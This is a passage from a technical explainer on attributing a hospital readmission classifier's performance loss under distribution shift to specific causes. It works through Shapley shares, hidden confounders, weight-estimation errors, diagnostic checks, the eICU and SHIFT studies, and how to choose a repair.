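| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Has kidney disease | 18% | 34% |
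| Readmitted | 9% | 17% |
| Readmitted, given kidney disease | 27% | 36% |
| Has kidney disease, given readmission | 51% | 72% |

Only the age distribution changed. The relationships between variables are stable among patients of the same age, but nobody can check this without knowing the ages. Reddy and colleagues also report evidence that hidden common causes, such as age here, are widespread in standard tabular datasets.

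The hidden variable can also make two correctly recorded mechanisms change together, as in the earlier example of a hospital that signs a contract with a kidney clinic. One such contract could produce exactly the numbers in case 1. Suppose the hospital keeps the same mix of patients and takes on an equal number from the clinic, all of them over 75 and 98% of them with kidney disease. The proportion of patients who are over 75 and have kidney disease is then half of 10% plus half of 98%, or 54%. The other three groups also match the target of case 1.

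If the hospital had recorded referrals, the proportion of referred patients would be the only thing that changed, and it would get all 15.0 points. Without that record, the formula gives 10.2 points to age and 4.8 to kidney disease. These shares would be correct if the two shifts could have happened separately, but both came from the same change in referrals.

The assumptions of Zhang and colleagues exclude this situation, but an analyst can't check them with only one source and one target, because two separate changes could produce the same data. If a longer record shows age and kidney disease shifting in the same months at several hospitals, a common cause becomes more likely. The analyst can then merge the two players and report one share of 15.0 points until someone finds the cause.

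Faults in data processing, such as the failed join described earlier, can also make several variables appear to shift together. Leest and colleagues note that existing attribution methods, with or without a causal graph, do not explicitly separate such faults from changes in the population.

### Wrong estimation models

Even with the right graph and all relevant variables, the analyst has to estimate losses that nobody has measured. In case 3, the hospital needs the error rate when all the inputs have shifted but the labels still depend on them as they did in the source. That rate is 24.4%. Suppose the hospital gets the importance weights from a logistic regression that distinguishes source cases from target cases, with separate terms for age and kidney disease but none for their combination.

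| Patients | Correct weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Over 75 only | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Kidney disease only | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| Both | 5.40 | 3.94 |

With these weights, rescaled to average 1, the estimated error rate is 20.8%. If the hospital switches the inputs first and the label relationship second, it attributes 9.0 points to concept shift instead of 5.4. The extra 3.6 points come from the simple model.

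The hospital can find this fault without labels. In the reweighted source, 42% of patients have both conditions, compared with 54% in the target. The average weight alone, 0.95 here, would be less informative.

#### Logistic regression or boosted trees

Zhang and colleagues measured how errors in the weights affect the shares in a version of their regression example where they could calculate the exact shares. These were −0.064 for x and 0.169 for y given x. (These values require a source mean of 1, but the setup they describe has a mean of 0.) They compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The table gives the typical error of each share, which is the square root of the mean squared error they report.

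| Cases | Logistic, x | Logistic, y given x | XGBoost, x | XGBoost, y given x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 or less | 0.04 |

With logistic regression, the error for x is as large as the share itself and does not shrink between 1,000 and 50,000 cases, although the paper describes the errors from logistic regression as relatively small. XGBoost needs far more data. With 1,000 cases, its typical error for y given x exceeds the true share, and logistic regression does better.

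They explain the lasting error by saying that a linear model is too simple to distinguish source from target. This makes sense for y given x, because the log density ratio contains x² and xy. But it doesn't explain the error for x, because two normal distributions with the same variance have a log ratio that is linear in x, which logistic regression should be able to learn.

Estimation errors also give small shares to mechanisms that have not changed. Zhang and colleagues derive a rough bound on such a share. The bound grows with the error in that mechanism's weights and with the size of the other shifts. A small share next to a large one is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism with the small share changed.

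#### Linear models of the loss

A model of the loss can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the analyst applies the Oaxaca-Blinder formula to case 1 with only age and kidney disease as regressors. The best linear fit in the source dataset has coefficients of 13.4 points for age and 15.2 for kidney disease. Age then accounts for 5.4 points of the increase and kidney disease for 6.1. The formula counts the remaining 3.5 points as a change in the coefficients, and so as concept shift, although the four error rates are the same in both datasets.

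Comparing the fitted error rates with the observed ones in the source reveals the problem. The linear model predicts 33% for patients with both conditions, where the observed rate is 40%, and 19% for those with only kidney disease, where the observed rate is 10%.

In real data, the analyst doesn't know the correct ranking and may see only that the methods disagree. Methods disagreed in the simulation by Singh and colleagues in which only the relationship between the label and the input variables changed. Their method ranked Z₃ first, but an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition with a logistic transformation ranked it second to last. A random forest that predicted the errors ranked Z₂ highly, probably because it measured which variables predict performance rather than which explain the change in it.

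A logistic regression of the label, with separate coefficients for source and target, ranked Z₁ first. This is puzzling because, in the main text, the coefficient of Z₁ changed by only 0.2 and that of Z₃ by 1.0, so a correctly fitted regression of this form should have ranked Z₃ first. The simulation shows that the choice of model can change the ranking, but it isn't strong evidence about which of these models to trust.

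More flexible models and combined estimators can reduce estimation errors, but if an arrow in the graph is reversed, they only bring the estimates closer to the wrong shares of the performance change.

### A classifier that fits badly

The shares can be entirely correct and still leave open whether the classifier is at fault. In the regression example of Zhang and colleagues, suppose the mean of x rises from 0 to 1 and the true slope is 1 in both datasets. The share of x is then (1 − φ)², where φ is the model's coefficient:

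- If φ is 1, the shift in x costs nothing.
- If φ is 0.9, it raises the loss by 0.01.
- If φ is 0.5, it raises the loss by 0.25.

The shift is the same each time, and the whole increase comes from the model's wrong slope, so retraining can remove the increase. If the true slope also falls from 1 to 0.5, the smallest share of x that any fixed coefficient can give is 0.0625, at a coefficient of 0.75.

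A model can learn a wrong slope even when it is trained carefully. Reddy and colleagues give an example with several datasets that differ in the average value of a hidden cause. The label rises with the input within each dataset, but a linear regression fitted to the pooled data has a negative slope. A hidden variable can therefore make the classifier wrong and also distort the later explanation of its errors.

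In the regression example, x has no effect on how unpredictable y is, so a perfect model has the same average loss before and after the input shift. But with the 0-1 loss, even the best possible classifier can lose accuracy when the inputs shift. The earlier classifier that predicts "no readmission" for everyone is an example. The readmission risks in the four groups are 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%, so most patients in every group do not return, and no rule that uses only age and kidney disease can make fewer errors. The classifier's error rate still rises by 15.0 points in case 1, because more patients now belong to the group whose outcome is hardest to predict. The shares of 10.2 and 4.8 points therefore do not reflect any fault in the classifier.

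Now suppose that the classifier also receives a blood test but makes poor use of it. The test result depends on age and kidney disease in the same way in both datasets. A better classifier would lower the error rate among patients with both conditions from 40% to 10% and match the old one in the other groups. The old classifier's shares are still 10.2 and 4.8 points, but the better classifier would avoid most of the increase.

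The additivity of Shapley values makes it possible to separate the two parts. The old classifier's error rate is the better classifier's error rate plus the difference between them, so the analyst can divide the change in each:

| | Age | Kidney disease | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the better classifier | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra errors of the old classifier | 8.4 | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| Errors of the old classifier | 10.2 | 4.8 | 15.0 |

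The better classifier makes errors at the same rate in all groups with at least one condition, so additional kidney disease among older patients does not raise its error rate. The entire share of the performance change attributed to kidney disease therefore comes from the old classifier's poor use of the blood test.

This calculation requires a second classifier, and nobody can prove from the data that it is the best possible one. A better classifier, or an input that hasn't been measured yet, might reduce the remaining 1.8 points. If every attempt to improve on the old classifier fails, its errors may be unavoidable with the available inputs, or the attempts may have used too little data or the wrong type of model.

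## Checking an attribution and deciding what to repair

Some of these faults leave traces that an analyst can look for before starting a repair. Six checks are worth running, though each misses certain errors.

### Six checks

The first check is to split the source at random and treat one part as the target. Nothing has shifted between the parts, so every share should be close to zero. Chance differences are larger in smaller samples, so the part treated as the target should be as large as the real target. At an error rate of 9.4%, with 1,000 cases in one part and 250 in the other, the difference between the two error rates has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Repeating the split a few hundred times shows how large each share can become by chance. The check cannot detect a wrong graph, because no mechanism differs between the parts under any graph. It also understates the noise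 in the real comparison, where the weights vary much more.

Next, the analyst creates a known shift. Resampling the source by age until 60% of patients are over 75 produces the target of case 2, so age should get 7.8 points and everything else zero. This tests the program and the estimates but not the graph. If the analyst wrongly believes that kidney disease affects age, and resamples by kidney disease until its prevalence reaches 34%, the wrong graph will look better than the correct one. Under the wrong graph, kidney disease gets the whole increase of 3.4 points, as the analyst expects. Under the correct graph, age gets 1.5 points and kidney disease 1.8, because resampling by disease changes the mechanisms of both variables.

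The third check compares the estimated loss of the full coalition with the measured target loss. A gap can indicate poor weights, a lack of overlap or a missing arrow, but reversed arrows usually leave no gap. The comparison is also imprecise. In case 1, with 1,000 cases on each side, the standard error is 2.8 points for the reweighted estimate and 1.4 points for the measured target loss, so a gap of 6 points could still be due to chance.

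Even when the full coalition's error rate matches perfectly, the estimates for the other coalitions can be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the odds that a patient of a given age comes from the target appear in the numerator of age's weight and in the denominator of kidney disease's weight. If the classifier used to estimate these odds gives 2 instead of 3 for older patients, the error cancels when both mechanisms switch, and the full coalition still has an error rate of 24.4%. But the shares become about 6 points for age and 9 for kidney disease, instead of 10.2 and 4.8.

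The fourth check, inspecting the weights of every coalition, reveals this error because the weights for switching age alone average 0.8 instead of 1. The reweighted cases should also have the intended mix of patients and an adequate effective sample size. This step also includes computing confidence intervals, but they account only for sampling error, so they can be narrow even when the graph is wrong.

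For the fifth check, the analyst repeats the calculation under every plausible graph and reports the range of each variable's share. If the directions of five arrows are uncertain, there are at most 32 graphs, which is manageable. In case 1, age's share ranges from 4.3 to 10.2 points. The range doesn't cover graphs that nobody considered, including those with an unrecorded common cause.

Finally, the analyst estimates the best attainable loss by training a new classifier on some of the labelled target cases, then compares the two classifiers on the rest. If the new one does clearly better, at least some of the old one's loss was avoidable, but this is hard to establish with a small sample. With 125 test cases and an error rate of 24.4%, each classifier's measured error rate has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

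### The intensive-care study

Zhang and colleagues went from an attribution to a repair in their study of deaths in intensive care. They used eICU, a database of 200,859 records from 208 US hospitals, and selected the four hospitals with the most records in the Midwest (10,056 patients) and in the South (7,836 patients). A model of boosted decision trees predicted death from vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data. The causal graph, whose nodes were mostly groups of variables, drew on earlier causal discovery work on the same database. To imitate a recent deployment, they used only 250 randomly chosen Southern patients as the target sample.

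Earlier work had found only small drops in performance in this setting, so the researchers enlarged the shift in age. They sampled 67% of the Midwestern training patients, making those under 63, the median age, five times as likely to be selected. The Brier score was then 0.0366 higher in the South, and age accounted for 0.0108 of that increase.

The researchers next acted as a hospital might. They compared the age distributions, saw that the South had many more older patients, and added older Midwestern patients to the source data. A model trained on the enlarged data performed 10.8% better in the South, and the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The model also did better than models retrained on the merged datasets or on the target sample alone. The researchers attribute this to the small number of target patients.

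The result partly supports the method, because the researchers knew that age had shifted and age received a clear share of the loss. They did not know how large that share should be, because the regions also differed naturally and the size of the planted age shift's effect on the Brier score was unknown. So the study doesn't verify the figure of 29.5%. The figure may also be imprecise, because there were so few target patients and XGBoost had large errors in small simulated samples.

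The success of the repair is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had removed older patients from the source, and adding older patients largely reversed that change. In a real hospital, nobody would know beforehand that older patients were underrepresented. The comparison with retraining also involves different amounts of data. Keeping 67% of about 5,000 training patients removes roughly 1,660, so restoring even half of them adds three times as many patients as the target sample contains. As a control, the researchers could have added the same number of younger patients to show how much of the gain came from age and how much from a larger training set.

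The 10.8% improvement in the South is a better measure of the repair than the 36.6% reduction in the gap, because the gap can also shrink if the model does worse on the Midwestern sample, which now contains more older patients. Nor does the 36.6% reduction confirm age's share of 29.5%, because that share describes a change in the population with the model held fixed, while the repair changed the model.

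### Revising a model on its top-ranked variables

Even when the true shares are unknown, one can test whether a ranking of variables is useful. Singh and colleagues did this in a simulation where only the relationship between the variables and the label had changed. For each explanation method, they fitted a revised model on target data, using the top-ranked variables, the baseline variables and the patient's old risk as inputs. If the top-ranked variables are the ones behind the change, a revised model that uses only a few of them should recover much of the lost performance.

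Revisions based on the paper's own ranking performed best with one, two or three variables. In the insurance study, their AUC matched or exceeded that of revisions based on a random forest's ranking. This includes ties, so the practical advantage there may be small.

This test is more objective than asking whether a ranking looks plausible, but it favours the method of Singh and colleagues. The revised model has the same inputs as their partly shifted label relationship, so a ranking based on that definition should do well.

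An accurate revision also doesn't prove that the ranking behind it is right. In the earlier example, where only the risk of younger patients with kidney disease rose, adding either age or kidney disease to the old risk separated the affected patients from the others. A method that ranks age first and one that ranks kidney disease first would therefore lead to equally accurate revisions.

### When opposite changes cancel

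All the attributions of Δ start from an average, which can hide a serious decline. Suppose that the mix of patients in the two-variable example stays as it was in the source, but the label relationship changes:

| Patients | Proportion | Error rate in source | Error rate in target | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 5.5% | 3.5% | −1.6 points |
| Over 75 | 20% | 25.0% | 33.0% | +1.6 points |
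| All | 100% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 0.0 points |

Age, kidney disease and the label relationship each get a share of zero. The calculation is correct, but the classifier now fails for a third of the older patients, up from a quarter.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents a method for such situations, called SHIFT. The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup worth protecting, such as 5% of patients, and the smallest decline that matters, such as 5 percentage points. SHIFT then runs two stages of hypothesis tests:

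1. Has any subgroup of at least that size suffered a larger decline than the chosen limit? One test asks this about the change in the inputs and another about the change in the label relationship.
2. If so, could a shift in one variable or a small set of variables account for the decline in every such subgroup, up to the limit?

There are too many subgroups to test them all. SHIFT therefore uses part of the data to search for a subgroup on which the classifier seems to have gotten worse, and tests that subgroup on the remaining data. In the table above, the older patients make up 20% of the population and their error rate rises by 8 points, so with enough data the search would find them.

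The second stage uses the same kinds of hypothetical shift as Singh and colleagues do, but doesn't assume that those shifts are correct. It starts from the hypothesis that a candidate explains the decline and discards the candidate if the data contradict this. Passing this test therefore doesn't prove that a variable caused the decline. With little data, the tests discard few candidates and the list is long. SHIFT also doesn't divide Δ among the candidates, so it complements Shapley shares but can't replace them.

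#### Tests of SHIFT

In one simulation, the relationship between the inputs and the label changed in a subgroup of about 8% of cases, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.5%. With 2,000 cases, SHIFT detected the change in only 56% of repetitions, but two general tests of whether distributions differ did worse, at 26% and 6%. When the mean of one input shifted instead, SHIFT detected the change in 94% of repetitions, and the other two tests detected it in 0% and 46%.

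Small subgroups require a lot of data. The researchers recommend at least 100 cases in the smallest subgroup of interest, which would be 40% of a 250-patient target sample like the one in the intensive-care study.

The researchers also applied SHIFT to a model of public health insurance trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% overall, but by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up about half of the target. Among five groups of variables, demographic variables could explain the declines. Singh and colleagues found a large share for annual income, but sex, age and race were baseline variables in their study and could not receive shares, so the two results don't directly conflict.

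The researchers then used data from 2,000 people in Louisiana to update the model in three ways. The first update used all the variables and applied to everyone. The second also applied to everyone but used only the variables related to employment, which a rival method had selected. The third combined the original prediction with the demographic variables and applied only to the affected subgroup. The table gives the AUC of each on other people from Louisiana.

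| Model | Everyone | Subgroup where the original declined | Subgroup where full retraining did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.692 | 0.590 | not reported |
| Retrained for everyone, all variables | 0.730 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| Retrained for everyone, employment variables | 0.730 | 0.649 | not reported |
| Updated for the subgroup, demographic variables | 0.748 | 0.677 | 0.664 |

All three updates helped overall. The targeted update had the highest AUC, but its 95% interval (0.728 to 0.768) overlaps with that of full retraining (0.710 to 0.750). The last column shows a larger difference, but the researchers had searched for a subgroup in which full retraining did badly, which favours any other model in the comparison. The intervals in that column are also very wide (0.246 to 0.592 and 0.468 to 0.836). The table still illustrates the risk that retraining for everyone can harm people whom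 the old model served well.

#### A fault in the records

The most convincing repair comes from the second study, of a readmission model trained at an academic hospital and used at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup containing about 42% of the safety-net hospital's patients. The number of emergency visits, which was also the model's most important input, was the top candidate for both the change in the inputs and the change in their relationship to the label.

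When one variable explains both kinds of change, its definition may have changed. The researchers checked how each hospital's data had been extracted and found that the two hospitals counted emergency visits differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test for a harmful change in the inputs was no longer significant. A non-significant result doesn't prove that no harm remained, and they don't report the accuracy after the correction. But anyone could confirm the specific fault they found by reading the extraction procedure, which makes it better evidence than a plausible ranking.

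To see how such a fault affects Shapley shares, suppose the classifier predicts "no readmission" for everyone and the patients are the same as in the source, but the hospital starts to record very mild kidney disease. Among the over-75s, recorded prevalence rises from 50% to 90%. The newly recorded patients have a readmission risk of only 10%, so the average risk of older patients with recorded kidney disease falls from 40% to 26.7%. The error rate stays at 9.4%, but kidney disease gets a share of +1.9 points and the label relationship gets −1.9 points. Shares of opposite sign are therefore a reason to check the recording procedure, although two real changes could also produce them.

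### Choosing a repair

Singh and colleagues describe how the type of shift can narrow the choice of repair. If a variable has a large share in the change of the inputs, the cause may be a difference in how common it is, how often it is missing, or how the hospital selects its patients. A large share in the change of the label relationship may reflect a real change in risk or one of the problems described earlier, such as a missing variable. These causes need different repairs, so the analyst can use the shares to decide where to investigate, then choose a repair based on the findings.

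| Cause | Evidence to look for | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier learned from too few cases of a kind that is now common | Extra training cases of this kind reduce its errors on them | Collect more of these cases |
| The source has enough such cases, but the model fits the former majority | Good overlap and an adequate effective sample size | Retrain on the reweighted source |
| Patients with the same old risk now share a different risk | Predicted and observed risks differ in a consistent way | Recalibrate the predicted risks |
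| The hospital records an input or the label differently | Differences in definitions or extraction code | Correct the recording |
| The new patients' outcomes are harder to predict | No new classifier does better | Measure new inputs, or rely less on the predictions |

Unlike reweighting, recalibration can correct a changed label relationship, but it may not affect decisions. Suppose a classifier outputs the source's true risks in case 3, where the readmission risk of patients with both conditions has risen from 40% to 50%. Correcting these patients' predicted risk to 50% lowers the Brier score by 0.0054. The error rate stays at 29.8%, because at a risk of 50% predicting readmission is wrong as often as predicting no readmission.

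A large share doesn't show that retraining will help. The shares in case 1 are the same whether the classifier already predicts as well as the inputs allow or, as in the earlier example, makes poor use of a blood test. Retraining gains nothing in the first situation, but in the second the better classifier lowers the target error from 24.4% to 8.2%. This reduction of 16.2 points is larger than the entire 15.0-point increase in error because the better classifier also removes errors that the old one was already making in the source. Those errors are not part of Δ, so no shift receives a share for them. To learn which situation it is in, the hospital must test a candidate repair on target patients held out of the training data, and it should compare the results within subgroups as well as overall.
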